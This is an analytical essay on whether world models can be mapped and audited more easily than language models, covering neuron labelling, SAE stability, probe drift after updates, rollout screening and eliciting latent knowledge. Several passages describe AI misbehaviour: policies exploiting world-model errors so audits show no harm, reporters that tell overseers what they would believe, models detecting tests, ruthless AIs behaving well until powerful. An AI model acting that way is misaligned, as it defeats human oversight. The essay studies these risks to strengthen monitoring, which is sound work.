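A first draft of all the labels would cost a laboratory less than one engineer's salary with the new method, and the models that write labels have improved greatly since 2024. Byrnes's point about sheer numbers is now a weak objection to drafting a map.

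That price doesn't cover most of what an overseer needs, though. Byrnes's network also has a billion links, and describing those at the cheapest rate would cost about $870,000. That is affordable, but a plan combines thousands of nodes. Ten million nodes form about 50 trillion pairs, which would cost $43 billion to label. Most pairs never occur together and could be skipped, but most dangerous plans would also be combinations that had not occurred before.

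Checking the labels would also add to the cost. Spending five minutes on each label in a 1% sample of 100,000 would take people about four person-years. This would give a good estimate of the error rate but wouldn't show which of the other 9.9 million labels were wrong. At an error rate of 5%, a plan of 3,000 nodes would contain about 150 misnamed ones. These estimates are all for short passages of text. A world model's states respond to video or sensor readings, which cost more to process and, as the robot experiments showed, are harder to describe.

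### Whether neurons were readable all along

Nick Cammarata launched OpenAI's neuron-labelling project and now works at the start-up Goodfire. In his essay *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, published on 15 October 2026, he argues that he and others misread the evidence for superposition. One neuron in an early image model fires for animal faces and the fronts of cars, which many researchers took as proof that networks pack unrelated concepts together. Cammarata now thinks it detects pointed objects. The Hindustan Times reports in *AI models may not be so opaque after all* (2026) that the neuron also fires for pool tables, but not for a dobermann's face or a snail's shell.

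He calls the pattern recursive generalisation, meaning that a neuron starts with one function and gains related ones during training. IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean'* (2026) gives his example of a language-model neuron that responds to "iy", then to "diy", then to "do it yourself". Someone who saw only the first and last would think them unrelated.

Using modern AI tools, Cammarata went back to GPT-2 XL and judged that about 70% of a random sample of 500 neurons had one main meaning. The margin of error for a sample that size is about four percentage points. In Qwen3-32B, a newer open model, he counted each neuron's two "poles" separately, since activity in opposite directions can mean different things. He estimates that about 90% of the poles have one main job and 7% have two, with 2% to 4% unexplained.

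Zvi Mowshowitz warns in *I Can See Everything* (2026) that the 1.7% and 90% figures measure different things. They come from different models, and having "one main job" is probably an easier standard for a neuron to meet than having its activity predicted word by word. Cammarata describes the audit as preliminary. Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, thinks the essay defines a single meaning too loosely and that several of its examples still look mixed.

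Nanda also worries about completeness. In an example the Hindustan Times reports, a neuron for pointed objects could be part of a plan to take over the world when it fires together with one for socks. This is the problem of pairs again, because an overseer with a correct label for every neuron still would not know what an unusual combination of them does.

If Cammarata is right, the outlook improves for world models as well, because his argument concerns how networks learn in general. But it would also remove one reason a world model such as Forch might be easier to interpret than a language model, since both would have little superposition.

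### Features that come and go between training runs

Researchers who map a model with an SAE also need to know how much of the map comes from the model. In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) trained 96 SAEs on the same layer of GPT-2 with the same data and settings, changing only the random starting point. Each SAE had 16,384 features, of which 64 were active at a time.

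For each feature in one SAE, they measured how many of the other 95 contained something similar. If $e_i$ is the feature's direction and $e_j^{(k)}$ is the direction of feature $j$ in SAE number $k$, the reappearance rate is

$$\hat p_i = \frac{1}{95}\sum_{k=1}^{95} \mathbf{1}\Big\{\max_j \cos\big(e_i, e_j^{(k)}\big) \ge 0.7\Big\}$$

The bracket equals 1 when the closest match lies within about 46 degrees and 0 otherwise. This threshold is stricter than it sounds, because unrelated directions in a space with hundreds of dimensions are usually close to 90 degrees apart.

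The average rate was about 0.75, but few features were near the average. Many reappeared in nearly every run, and a smaller group reappeared in almost none. The team called a feature stable if its rate was at least 95% and unstable if it was at most 5%.

Erasing stable features did much more damage than erasing unstable ones, both to the SAE's copy and to GPT-2's predictions. This was true even though the researchers erased four unstable features for every stable one, to account for unstable features switching on less often. The automatic labels also differed. The word "substring" appeared in 38.9% of the labels for unstable features and 11.3% of those for stable ones, while "phrase" appeared in 4.1% and 32.0%. Stable features were also 4.5 times as likely to have a label with a perfect score. GPT-5 could distinguish the two groups with 88% accuracy using only the labels.

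This suggests another way to filter features without naming them. Researchers could train many SAEs on one world model and start with the features that recur across them. On GPT-2, the recurring features tended to be the higher-level ones. But this filter would share a weakness with the perturbation test, because a fact that matters only occasionally could easily end up among the unstable features.

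Unstable features mostly lie in a smaller part of the activity space, and that part was much the same from run to run, so they are not simply noise. Gerasimov and colleagues interpret this as different SAEs finding the same region but drawing different axes through it. Suppose, for example, that every angle in a plane stood for a colour. One SAE might assign its features to red, yellow and blue, and another to orange, green and purple, and both would describe the plane correctly. This is a practical example of the rotation that the mathematics of identifiability leaves undetermined.

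The team also pooled features from many runs, removed duplicates, and built a new SAE from those most likely to reappear. After brief tuning, it reproduced the model's activity nearly as well as an ordinary SAE. Training more SAEs can therefore partly fix the instability. Reappearing is also better evidence than a good label that a feature reflects something the model learned, because an automatic labeller can describe nearly anything. The team cites earlier work in which SAEs trained on networks with random weights still got plausible labels.

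### Reading what a model is about to say

A labelled dictionary lists what a model can represent, but an overseer also needs to know how one idea leads to another. Circuit tracing, which Anthropic published in 2025, is meant to show this for one prompt at a time. Researchers train a network of sparse features to imitate the model's layers and substitute it for parts of the original. They then calculate how much each active feature contributed to the others and to the next word. The result is a graph that runs from the prompt, through intermediate features, to the answer.

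The best-known example is a rhyming couplet in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025). Claude 3.5 Haiku had to continue a poem whose first line ended in "grab it". Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were active before it began the second line, which ended in "rabbit". When the researchers suppressed the "rabbit" feature, the model wrote a different line ending in "habit". When they injected "green", the line ended in "green" and no longer rhymed. The model had selected the last word first and built the line towards it, much as the Sokoban network builds a route backwards from a target. Unlike in the Sokoban network, the researchers could label the planned state with the word itself.

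The method is far from complete. The sparse replacement matched the original model's output in only about half of cases. The graphs also treat the model's attention to earlier words as fixed, so they can't explain why it attends to those words. The team found the graphs satisfying for about a quarter of the prompts it tried, and understanding one took a few hours of human effort, even for prompts of a few dozen words.

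Newer tools provide less of this detail, but people can read their output immediately. The Jacobian lens, or J-lens, measures how small changes at one layer tend to affect the model's later activity, averages this over many positions in text, and uses the average to translate the layer's current state into words. Because some positions give very noisy measurements, Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, sort the activity into clusters, measure each cluster separately, and learn which clusters to discard. They report that this version, the J++ lens, more reliably reveals the intermediate ideas a model uses in its reasoning, though they describe the result as preliminary.

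Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) goes further and turns a model's internal state into readable sentences. The method then tries to reconstruct the state from those sentences, as an SAE does from its features. When it was applied to a model writing a couplet, the sentences described the model's candidate rhymes. In 2025, a trained researcher had needed a graph to find them.

Rebuilding the state from the text tests the text without human labels. If the sentences had left out something important, the state should be hard to rebuild. But a good reconstruction doesn't strictly prove that the words mean what they seem to mean, because two networks trained together could in principle develop a private code. Intervening on the state, as with "rabbit", still gives stronger evidence.

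### The laboratories change their aims

In April 2025 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, still hoped for something like a complete scan of a model. He wrote that looking inside a model might let developers systematically block all jailbreaks (tricks that make a model ignore its rules) and find out what dangerous knowledge it has, but by December 2026 the company's interpretability team had other priorities.

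In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Jack Lindsey (2026) explains that the team used to try to fully understand a network's mechanisms by breaking it into interpretable parts. The team now focuses on work likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. Fully explaining the mechanisms has proved difficult, but translating internal activity into text is proving tractable.

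Difficulty is only part of the explanation, and Lindsey writes more about urgency. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and OpenAI has reported that the written reasoning of GPT-6 Astra is harder to monitor than that of GPT-5.6 Sol. As models' writing becomes less informative, people need to learn more from what happens inside them. Anthropic already runs monitors based on the text-producing tools, but Lindsey does not consider them reliable enough to be the main defence.

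Google DeepMind had already made SAE research a lower priority. *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025* lists its interpretability team's post, *Negative Results for SAEs On Downstream Tasks and Deprioritising SAE Research*. The team had tried to detect users with harmful intentions, and an ordinary linear probe beat probes built on SAE features when the prompts were unfamiliar. In December 2025 Nanda, Smith and colleagues announced in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* a general move away from ambitious reverse-engineering towards problems where they could measure progress.

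In a talk about the change, *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* (2025), Nanda named Anthropic's study of Claude Sonnet 4.5 as an influence. The model sometimes detected that it was being tested, which makes a test less informative, and the researchers could suppress this detection by steering the model's internal activity. They only had to find one concept to do this and did not need to map the others.

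In a companion post, Google DeepMind's team writes that interpretability is good at qualitative insights, including surprising ones, but "weak at being complete or precise". The team therefore wants to use it to incriminate a model in a particular case, for example by showing that a harmful action came from scheming rather than confusion. The team does not expect to prove that a model is safe in general.

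In Forch's proposal, rejecting a policy because its rollouts contain a massacre is incrimination, and a partial map may be enough for that. Approving a policy because its rollouts look harmless would require something close to the general proof that Google DeepMind's team has given up on, since the harm might lie in something the map leaves out.

OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026) describes three approaches the company invests in: fixed sets of test tasks, observation of models in real use, and AI agents that try to provoke bad behaviour. Each has acknowledged weaknesses, and none depends on a map of the model's concepts.

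### Which difficulties a world model would share

The most obvious difference is size, which at present supports Forch's expectation that the world model will be compact. The DreamerV3 that played Minecraft has 200 million parameters, while the largest language models have trillions, but it represents only one game. A language model needs millions of features because its training text mentions millions of things, including London boroughs, and a world model that covered as much would presumably need a similar number. Forch told Byrnes that he couldn't give an example of a use much beyond self-driving cars and other autonomous robots. A compact world model is quite plausible for a car, because driving doesn't require concepts such as poisons and central banks, but a system that could found companies or do research would have to include them.

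Superposition doesn't give world models or language models a clear advantage in interpretability. Any network that has to represent many features with few neurons is under pressure to pack them together, and the pressure is stronger in compact networks. Forch suggested that the problem might lie in policy networks, and that a world model on its own would be easier to read. But the large video encoders that Joseph and colleagues probed had no policy, and they still spread an object's direction of motion over dozens of patterns.

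Language models are much easier to interpret because they work in text. Both the J-lens and the natural language autoencoder rely on the model's existing connection between internal states and words, which a JEPA trained on video lacks. Developers could train a language model to describe the JEPA's latent states, as some researchers already train models to describe another model's activity. They would need either a source of correct descriptions, such as a simulator's record of each scene, or the test used by Anthropic's tool, which checks whether a state can be restored from its description. Either is worth trying, but the language model would have to learn what the states mean from scratch, and it could describe only the concepts people have words for.

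Language models are also easier to interpret because of where their concepts come from. People wrote nearly all of the text these models learned from, so most of what the models represent is something a person once thought worth saying. In *You Are What You Eat*, Pepin Lehalleur, Hoogland and colleagues (2025) argue more generally that patterns in the training data shape a model's internal structure. A world model learns from camera images and the results of its own actions, which nobody has already divided into concepts.

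Forch would answer that a brain-like learner faced with the same world should divide it as brains do. *Tracing Thought in Language Models*, a primer on Anthropic's work, offers some support for this, taking the resemblance between artificial networks and the visual system as a sign that some intelligent systems converge on the same techniques. But the resemblance is strongest for simple features such as edges, and Feather and colleagues found that networks' later stages treated static as equivalent to pictures of objects. Sharing a learning algorithm may help more than sharing a world, but nobody can test that until someone works out the algorithm. Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues point out that two networks can perform equally well on their training data while computing their answers in essentially different ways.

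Forch's strongest point is that the world model is separate from the policy. A language model mixes its knowledge of the world with its choice of the next word, so a feature for "poison" might help it interpret a question, plan an answer or refuse to give one. In an agent like DreamerV3, researchers can run the world model without the actor and see what it predicts. Today's designs do have this separation, although the Sokoban agent planned inside its policy. *World-Model Interpretability Is All We Need* proposes a common format for concepts, which would help further but is still a conjecture.

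Some concept labels are easier to check in a world model than in a language model, and others are harder. To test a state for "a car is approaching", researchers can place a car in a simulator at an exact distance and speed, change one thing at a time, and repeat this a million times. Language-model researchers rarely have such exact answers, since nobody can measure whether a paragraph is sarcastic. But they can amplify a feature and read the result in seconds, whereas testing a change to a robot's world model means having the robot attempt its task again. Simulators also only help with concepts they can reproduce. A world model's states for trust, fraud or a government's intentions would be at least as hard to check as a language model's features for them, and researchers would have no text to help.

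Forch's claim is therefore believable for a car but doubtful for the human-level system that he and Byrnes were discussing. A car's world model is small, its important concepts are physical, and a simulator can check them. As a system's knowledge approaches a person's in breadth, all three advantages shrink and the lack of text matters more.

### How much clearer is clear enough

Byrnes's argument does not depend on the outcome of this comparison, which he dismisses as a red herring in *New version of “Intro to Brain-Like-AGI Safety”*. He has also argued that if a language model does a task with a trillion unlabelled parameters and some other system does it with a billion, both are inscrutable.

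In another exchange, a commenter suggested that researchers could build systems that are easier to understand than neural networks. Byrnes asked him to compare two image classifiers, one a neural network with 100 million weights and the other 5 million lines of Python code with a million variables that have nonsense names. Byrnes granted that the Python is obviously less inscrutable, but said the difference isn't huge.

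The commenter replied that code has a discrete structure, so people can more easily prove things about it or automatically transform it into an equivalent form that is easier to understand. He also gave an example of a needlessly obscure network, which had learned to do clock arithmetic using Fourier transforms, which combine waves. Its method would be harder to follow than the obvious program even if it were copied faithfully into Python.

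Byrnes thought the example was not typical, because the obvious program for clock arithmetic has no unlabelled parameters, while any program for a real-world task must have some. People can recognise tens of thousands of kinds of objects by sight, so a program that does the same can't be short. He expected automatic tidying to make such a program less inscrutable, but still inscrutable. A proof about the code also would not show what an AI will do in the real world, because the proof doesn't include the real world.

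The labelling work suggests that Byrnes's Python program would be a little easier to understand than he implies. Language models can now work on a million nonsense names, since a variable's use in the code is evidence of its meaning, and anyone can run the code to check a guess. At EleutherAI's prices, a million labels would cost between about $900 and $6,000. Somebody would still have to work out what the 5-million-line program will do, even with mostly sensible variable names.

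A smaller world model would help most with that remaining work. Reducing ten million nodes to one million cuts the cost of labelling individual nodes by a factor of ten, which hardly matters because that cost was already small. It also cuts the number of possible pairs by a factor of a hundred, which lowers the cost of labelling them from $43 billion to about $430 million. A compact model therefore helps more than Byrnes's asteroid comparison suggests, at least for effects that involve only two or three concepts. For a plan that lists a few thousand nodes, there are too many possible combinations to label on any budget with either size of model, so an overseer would have to understand what the nodes do together in that particular plan.

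## Checking plans in a system that keeps running and learning

Even if every node in Byrnes's network had a correct name, an overseer would still have to work out what the few thousand nodes in a plan do together. Forch would avoid that by screening the policy before release instead of reading its plans.

### Screening a policy with rollouts

Forch's comments on Byrnes's post add up to this procedure:

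1. Train the whole agent, then separate the world model from the policy.
2. Map the world model's states, so that people can tell what a rollout contains.
3. Let the policy choose actions from many starting situations while the world model predicts what follows. Some situations can be honeypots, which offer the policy a tempting chance to misbehave.
4. Look for mass deaths, for significantly more harm than people cause in daily life, and for strange distant effects that were no part of the goal.
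5. Discard any policy that looks suspicious.
6. Run an approved policy at full speed.

The audit looks for ruthless sociopathy. Byrnes's *Why we should expect ruthless sociopath ASI* describes an AI with this trait as happy to lie, cheat and steal whenever that benefits it, and indifferent to who lives or dies.

Roboticists already do something similar. *Evaluating Gemini Robotics Policies in a Veo World Simulator* (Choromanski, Devin and colleagues, 2025) adapted Google's video generator Veo 2 to predict what a two-armed robot's four cameras would show after a given series of movements. The team ran eight policies in the simulator and checked its predictions against more than 1,600 real trials. It ranked the policies accurately but predicted lower success rates than the robots achieved. The team then edited hazards into the starting images. When instructed "Quick, grab the red block!", one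 policy touched a person's hand with the gripper. When instructed to close a laptop, it did so without first removing a pair of scissors. Both failures recurred when the team rebuilt the scenes with real props.

So screening can catch real hazards, and it needed no map here because people watched the videos of these eight-second episodes. Labels become necessary for harms that a picture doesn't show, and for rollouts that are too long or numerous to watch. Byrnes has in mind an AI that founds companies and runs them for years. At his rate of five consultations a second, one year is about 158 million steps, while the latent rollouts of today's small agents can go badly wrong within 30 steps.

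A world model can also hide a policy's weaknesses. Zhang, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *WorldFailBench*, compared how robot policies failed in seven world models with how they failed in conventional simulators and on a real humanoid robot. One test used pairs of similar scenes in which a small change, such as moving a basket, makes a policy much less successful. If $S(x)$ is the success rate in scene $x$, the error for one pair is

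$$\big|\,[S_{\text{ref}}(x_1) - S_{\text{ref}}(x_2)] - [S_{\text{wm}}(x_1) - S_{\text{wm}}(x_2)]\,\big|$$

where "ref" stands for the reference simulator and "wm" for the world model. Say that moving the basket cuts success from 80% to 20% in the reference, but only from 80% to 65% in the world model. The world model has the right direction, but it misses 45 points of the drop. On the pairs from one simulator, RoboTwin, 95.2% of the world models' responses understated the change. An auditor who moved the basket in such a model would conclude that the policy could cope.

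Errors like this weaken step 4. People die on the roads every day, so a death in a rollout doesn't by itself show that a driving policy is unacceptable. Forch's comparison with ordinary human harm handles this sensibly, but it needs accurate rates. Measuring rare harms also takes many rollouts. If $n$ independent rollouts contain no catastrophe, an auditor can say with 95% confidence only that the risk per rollout is below about $3/n$. Ruling out a one-in-a-million risk at that confidence takes about three million rollouts, even in a perfect world model. The starting situations must also resemble those the policy will meet, but *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (2026) points out that no finite set of tests reflects everything a policy encounters over its working life.

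Another difficulty arises when a policy is audited in the same world model it was trained in. According to *World Models for Embodied Intelligence* (2026), one learned model can be used for both. DreamerV3's actor learns entirely from its world model's rollouts, and *Towards Safe World Models* (2026) explains that optimisation can favour actions whose outcomes the model predicts too optimistically. If 1,000 plans are equally good and the prediction errors follow a bell curve, the plan that looks best will be overrated by about 3.2 standard deviations on average. *World Models for Robotic Manipulation* (2026) warns that a policy may learn to exploit such errors instead of learning a real skill. If the model wrongly predicts that pedestrians always jump aside, the policy can learn to drive at them, and an audit in the same model will show no injuries. A second world model, trained separately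 on different data, would probably catch some of these cases.

How far developers can trust a pass also depends on how common dangerous policies are. Suppose the screen passes 90% of harmless policies and 5% of dangerous ones. If half of all trained policies are dangerous, about 5% of the policies that pass will be dangerous. If 99% are dangerous, which is closer to Byrnes's view that ruthlessness is the default, about 85% of those that pass will be. Developers who kept retraining until a policy passed would then usually end up with a dangerous one that the screen had missed. Forch's procedure therefore works best if Byrnes is wrong about what training produces.

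### How many states are active at once

Reading plans, if still necessary, would be a much smaller job if Forch is right that far fewer than a hundred high-level states are active at any time. Research on human memory supports his claim. In 1956 George Miller put the limit of short-term memory at about seven items, and Nelson Cowan later argued for about four.

But a single item can be as large as "my sister's wedding", which stands for hundreds of remembered details, so a handful of items could easily account for Byrnes's few thousand nodes. People also act on many things they aren't holding in mind. An experienced driver steers and brakes while thinking about dinner, and someone overseeing a driving system would care about the steering.

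DreamerV3's design fixes part of the count. *DreamingV2* (2022) describes a format similar to that of DreamerV3's predecessor, with 32 discrete variables of 32 possible values each. Exactly 32 of the 1,024 values are always active, whether the agent is in an empty corridor or a battle. Hafner and colleagues used the same number of variables in every size of DreamerV3 but raised the number of values per variable from 16 in the smallest model to 96 in the largest. A count of 32 would satisfy Forch, but nothing makes each variable a high-level concept, and 32 variables with 32 values each have about $10^{48}$ combinations. The agent also has a memory of 1,024 to 12,288 numbers, for which "active" has no obvious meaning.

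Developers choose how many features are active in an SAE, and *Sparse but Wrong* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2025) shows that a poor choice corrupts the features themselves. The paper used artificial data made from 50 known features, of which 11 were active on average. An SAE allowed only 5 active features learned blends of features that tend to occur together. Training rewards these blends because they reproduce the data more accurately, with a squared error of 2.73 against 4.88 for an SAE with the true features and the same limit.

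They propose a way to look for the right number when nobody knows the true features. If $d_i$ is the direction of feature $i$ and there are $h$ features, they compute the average overlap between pairs:

$$c = \frac{2}{h(h-1)} \sum_{i<j} \big|\cos(d_i, d_j)\big|$$

Blended features contain some of the same concepts, so they overlap more. In the artificial data, $c$ was lowest at the true number of active features. On two small language models, $c$ rose sharply when the SAE had fewer than about 200 active features, and SAEs near that number were best at identifying known concepts. Many public SAEs have fewer than 100. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso caution that $c$ is better at ruling out numbers that are much too low than at finding the exact optimum.

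The figure of 200 includes low-level facts, such as that a word starts with "C", so it doesn't refute Forch. But it does suggest that nobody should build his number into the tool. If a developer limited an SAE to a few dozen features so that overseers had less to read, the overseers might get short lists of blended concepts.

### The load of checking every plan

Five plans a second is 432,000 a day. At 3,000 nodes each, that is about 1.3 billion node readings a day for one AI, not counting edits to the world model, which are equally frequent. The table gives the staff needed to read one AI's plans, assuming three-word labels, a reading speed of 250 words a minute and eight-hour shifts. The last column assumes that most consultations belong to a plan already under way, so people need to read only one new plan a minute.

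| Labels per plan | Reading time per plan | Staff at five plans a second | Staff at one plan a minute |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3,000 | 36 minutes | 32,400 | 108 |
| 100 | 1.2 minutes | 1,080 | 4 |

Forch's assumption about active states, together with the slower rate, reduces the staff needed from the population of a small town to four people per AI. That might be acceptable for a system that runs a power grid, but not for the 100,000 copies that Byrnes imagines at a rival firm. Working out what the labelled items would do together would also take much longer than reading a list of their labels.

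Mistakes would limit a monitor more than computing power would. A linear probe that takes 3,000 numbers per plan performs 1.3 billion multiplications a day, which a phone can do in seconds. But a false-alarm rate of 1% would produce 4,320 false alarms a day for each AI. Reducing that to ten a day requires a rate of about one in 43,000, and a threshold that strict will miss more of the dangerous plans. Neighbouring plans resemble each other, so the alarms would come in clusters that people could dismiss together, but somebody would still have to judge each cluster.

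The monitor also needs a way to identify harm. A list of forbidden states might be enough for "a pedestrian is in front of the wheels". For harm that comes from a combination of ordinary states, an automatic checker would have to predict the plan's results, detect harm in the predicted states, and compare it with what would happen without the plan. Developers would have to train the checker on examples with correct answers, but the most important examples are those where people can't tell whether harm has occurred.

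### A reader that reports what people would believe

*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) analyses how such training could go wrong. Its example is the SmartVault, a building that protects a diamond. An AI predicts what the security camera will show after each possible sequence of actions, and a planner picks the sequence whose predicted video looks best to people. Some sequences would let a thief take the diamond while the camera shows it safely in place, and the planner could pick one of these because it judges only the predicted video.

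If the AI predicted the fake picture because it predicted the tampering, its internal state must reflect the tampering somehow. The developers add a reporter, a network that reads the internal state and answers questions such as "Is the diamond still there?" They train it on simple cases where people can be sure of the answer, and hope it will still answer truthfully in harder cases.

At least two quite different reporters would do equally well in that training. Let $z$ be the AI's internal state, $v$ the video, $a$ the actions and $q$ the question:

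$$\text{direct translator: } A\big(q,\ T(z)\big) \qquad\qquad \text{human simulator: } A\big(q,\ H(v, a)\big)$$

$T$ translates the AI's state into concepts that people use, $H$ predicts what a person would believe after seeing the video and the actions, and $A$ answers the question from either result. Answers based on $T$ and $H$ agree whenever people can tell what happened, and the developers train only on such cases. The answers differ when a plan is clever enough to fool people. If people make a mistake in the training data, the human simulator, which uses $H$, fits the data better because it copies the mistake.

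Christiano and colleagues consider an AI that reasons with a Bayes net, much like Byrnes's imaginary network. A person might have one node for the diamond's location, with values such as "in the vault" and "in a robber's pack". The AI might instead have a node for each point in space, recording what is there. The direct translator would search those points for the diamond. Such a function exists, but they found no guarantee that training would produce it rather than the human simulator.

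*ARC's first technical report* describes the core difficulty as learning to map between an AI's model of the world and a human's. The Alignment Research Center (ARC) also held a contest for solutions, and *ELK prize results* describes one idea that uses pairs of worlds with identical videos. In one world the diamond is safe, and in the other somebody has stolen it and hacked the camera. A human simulator has to give the same answers in both, so developers could reward reporters whose answers differ. A reporter might still earn that reward by responding to some irrelevant difference between the worlds, so it would need further checks.

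The same problem can affect a map that nobody trained as a reporter. Automatic labelling names a state from the inputs that activate it. The clips that activate a state for "somebody has tampered with the camera" may look exactly like clips of a safe diamond, and a labeller seeing only the clips would probably write "diamond in place". Researchers could catch the error with an intervention, switching the state off to see whether the world model's prediction of what a guard will find in the vault the next morning changes.

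A simulator helps more, because it records where the diamond is even when no camera shows it. Developers can include thefts that would fool a person, and a human simulator, which reports what a person would believe, would get those training examples wrong. That makes the problem much more manageable for driving, where a simulator records the child behind the parked van. Nobody has an equivalent record of undetected frauds. Forch wondered whether anyone could have decoded from Stalin's mind how many people died under his regime, and thought it is possible in general to decode whether a person has just hurt or manipulated somebody. A decoder for manipulation would have to learn from cases that somebody noticed, so it might learn to detect only the kinds that people notice.

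### How long a label lasts

A correct label can become wrong if the network keeps learning. DreamerV3 learns while it plays. On Atari games, Hafner and colleagues updated its weights once every 128 steps, or about 1.5 million times in 200 million steps.

Brains change too, even when behaviour stays the same. *Changes in perceptual sampling contribute to representational drift* describes a study by Driscoll and colleagues of mice that had learned to run a T-shaped maze almost perfectly. Neurons in the parietal cortex gradually changed which part of the maze they responded to most, so a decoder trained on one day's recordings did progressively worse on later days. Neuroscientists call this gradual change representational drift, and *Representational drift without synaptic plasticity* lists reports of it from brain areas involved in smell, sight, hearing, movement and memory. The labels on a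 brain-like world model might therefore become inaccurate even while the model does a job it had already mastered.

Fortunately, drift seems partly orderly. According to *Coordinated Representational Drift Across the Mouse Cortex*, earlier work on single brain regions found changes consistent with a rotation or reflection of the whole population's activity, which preserves the distances between its states. Such a change would make the labels on single neurons wrong without losing any information, like the rotation that blended the car's distance with the daylight. Researchers who had recorded the same situations before and after the change could calculate the rotation and use it to update every label, without having to work out the labels from scratch.

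Drift may also be controllable. In *The dentate gyrus controls hippocampal representational drift*, GoodSmith, Madar and colleagues (2026) suppressed one group of cells in the hippocampus, a region important for memory, and drift in a connected area fell markedly. They also found that drift happened mainly around the transitions between episodes rather than continuously. If an artificial system worked the same way, its developers would know when to check the labels, but we can't assume it would.

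Experiments on language models provide more direct evidence about artificial networks. Duan (2026), in *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?*, trained linear probes on two models to detect, for example, harmful requests and personal information, then froze the probes and updated the models in twelve ways. Duan scored the probes by AUC, the chance that a probe ranks a random positive example above a random negative one, so 0.5 is guessing. Quantisation, which stores a model's numbers less precisely to save memory, lowered the AUC by 0.05 or more in 1% to 3% of cases. Fine-tuning, a short period of further training, lowered it by that much in 43% to 54% of cases.

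The AUC understates the problem for an overseer who can tolerate few false alarms. For the probe that detects harmful requests, the median fall in AUC across all updates was only 0.024. But at a false-alarm rate of 1%, the share of harmful requests the probe caught fell by 10 percentage points.

New probes trained on the updated models recovered most of the loss, so the information had mostly moved. Duan also repaired the old probes without labels by realigning the new activity with the old. In a targeted test, this worked in all 111 cases that needed repair. *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models* (2026) instead describes each state by its similarity to a set of reference examples. These similarities stay the same if the state and the examples rotate together. After one small model was trained further to refuse requests, ordinary probes lost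 8 to 10 points of AUC out of 100, while probes that used these similarities lost fewer than 5.

Reinforcement learning, which Byrnes considers unavoidable, may do more lasting damage. In *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training* (2026), a model was trained with a reward for writing code. A frozen probe's score fell from 0.864 to 0.714, and a new probe trained at the end reached 0.792. Retraining the probe therefore recovered only about half of the loss. Either the model had discarded the rest of the information, or a probe of that kind could no longer extract it.

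The results for SAEs seem to conflict. *A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning* (Chopra, 2026) fine-tuned a small model, Gemma 3 1B, on 2,000 examples of a reasoning task. In a late layer, the model's activity on the same text had a cosine similarity of 0.96 before and after fine-tuning, but the similarity of the SAE's features was only 0.557. Yet *DLM-Scope* (2026) reports that SAEs trained on a base model worked almost as well on its instruction-tuned version as SAEs trained for that version, except at the deepest layer.

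Chopra tested whether the same features were active on the same text, while *DLM-Scope* tested whether the SAE's copy could still replace the model's activity. A dictionary can still describe a model well after the model's response to a given text changes. Some of the changes Chopra found may therefore be real changes in what the model represents, which a good map should show. To distinguish these from outdated labels, researchers would have to recheck the labels on the updated model.

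Larger changes to a model make a map of it less reliable. *Learning to Read Out* (2026) found that an SAE fitted to a small model at the end of training failed on versions from early in training. But an SAE can still work after considerable damage to a network if the network learns nothing new. *How Pruning Reshapes Features* (2026) found that one of Google's SAEs missed 1.1% of the variation in Gemma 3's activity before pruning, and only 2.4% after a careful method had removed half of the weights. Learning could make a map unreliable, though age alone wouldn't, and a world model that learned for years while in use would change much more than a language model does during a short period of fine-tuning.

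### One audit or many

Forch's approved policy runs at full speed after a single audit. For that to be safe, the developers have to freeze the world model as well as the policy. DreamerV3's actor takes the latent state as its input, so if the world model keeps learning, the policy can behave differently even if its own weights stay fixed.

Freezing both is practical for a car. A manufacturer can release one version, collect recordings from the road, train the next version at the factory, and audit it before it replaces the old one. Forch accepts that the test might take a while, but says that skipping it for self-driving cars would be insane.

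Byrnes is thinking of an AI that does whatever a capable adult can do over months and years. To run a company, it would have to learn about customers, employees and rivals that didn't exist at the time of the audit. A frozen network could keep notes instead of changing its weights, but then the auditors would have to anticipate what it might write.

Regular audits are a compromise. If developers ran the system for seven days and then paused it for a one-day audit, they would lose an eighth of its working time. They could instead copy the system once a week and audit the copy while the original kept running. That would avoid the lost time, but the running system would be up to eight days of learning ahead of the last audited version. Whether eight days is short enough depends on how fast the system learns and how much damage it could do in that time.

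Duan's repair method suggests that keeping old labels in place between audits could take little work, which partly answers Byrnes's worry about analysing a changing model afresh. But realignment can't name a concept that the system has learned since the last audit. It also can't show that the policy has found a new use for a state whose label is still correct, so each audit would need new rollouts too.

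Byrnes's last objection is that a careful firm loses to a careless one. The strength of this objection depends on how much the check slows the AI down. If a person spent 36 minutes reading each plan that the AI produced in a fifth of a second, the AI would be slowed by a factor of about 10,000, and no company could compete at that speed. A weekly pause that reduced output by an eighth could be made up with about 14% more machines. In *New version of “Intro to Brain-Like-AGI Safety”*, Byrnes uses the same argument against building AIs that have no preferences about the future. He expects them to achieve little and to lose to a rival's AI that has such preferences. A safety measure that removes abilities is harder to make up for with extra machines than one that only takes time.

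Forch doubted that companies benefit from carelessness, because a company that deploys AI in the real world without a sound world model has to tolerate a lot of collateral damage, some of it to itself. This argument is reasonable for failures that appear early, such as cars that crash in their first week, but it is weaker for an AI that behaves well until it is powerful enough that it no longer has to.

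Forch also replied that if any delay is fatal, solving alignment isn't enough either, because whoever solves it must also be faster than everyone else. He would rather persuade governments and companies to agree to an embargo on superintelligence research. He is right that the objection counts against almost every safety measure, not just his own. But his reply makes the audit depend on rules that also bind careless firms. Such rules seem more likely for cars, which already need approval before sale in many countries, than for software that a firm can run privately. Neither he nor Byrnes offered evidence of how much delay a company could survive.
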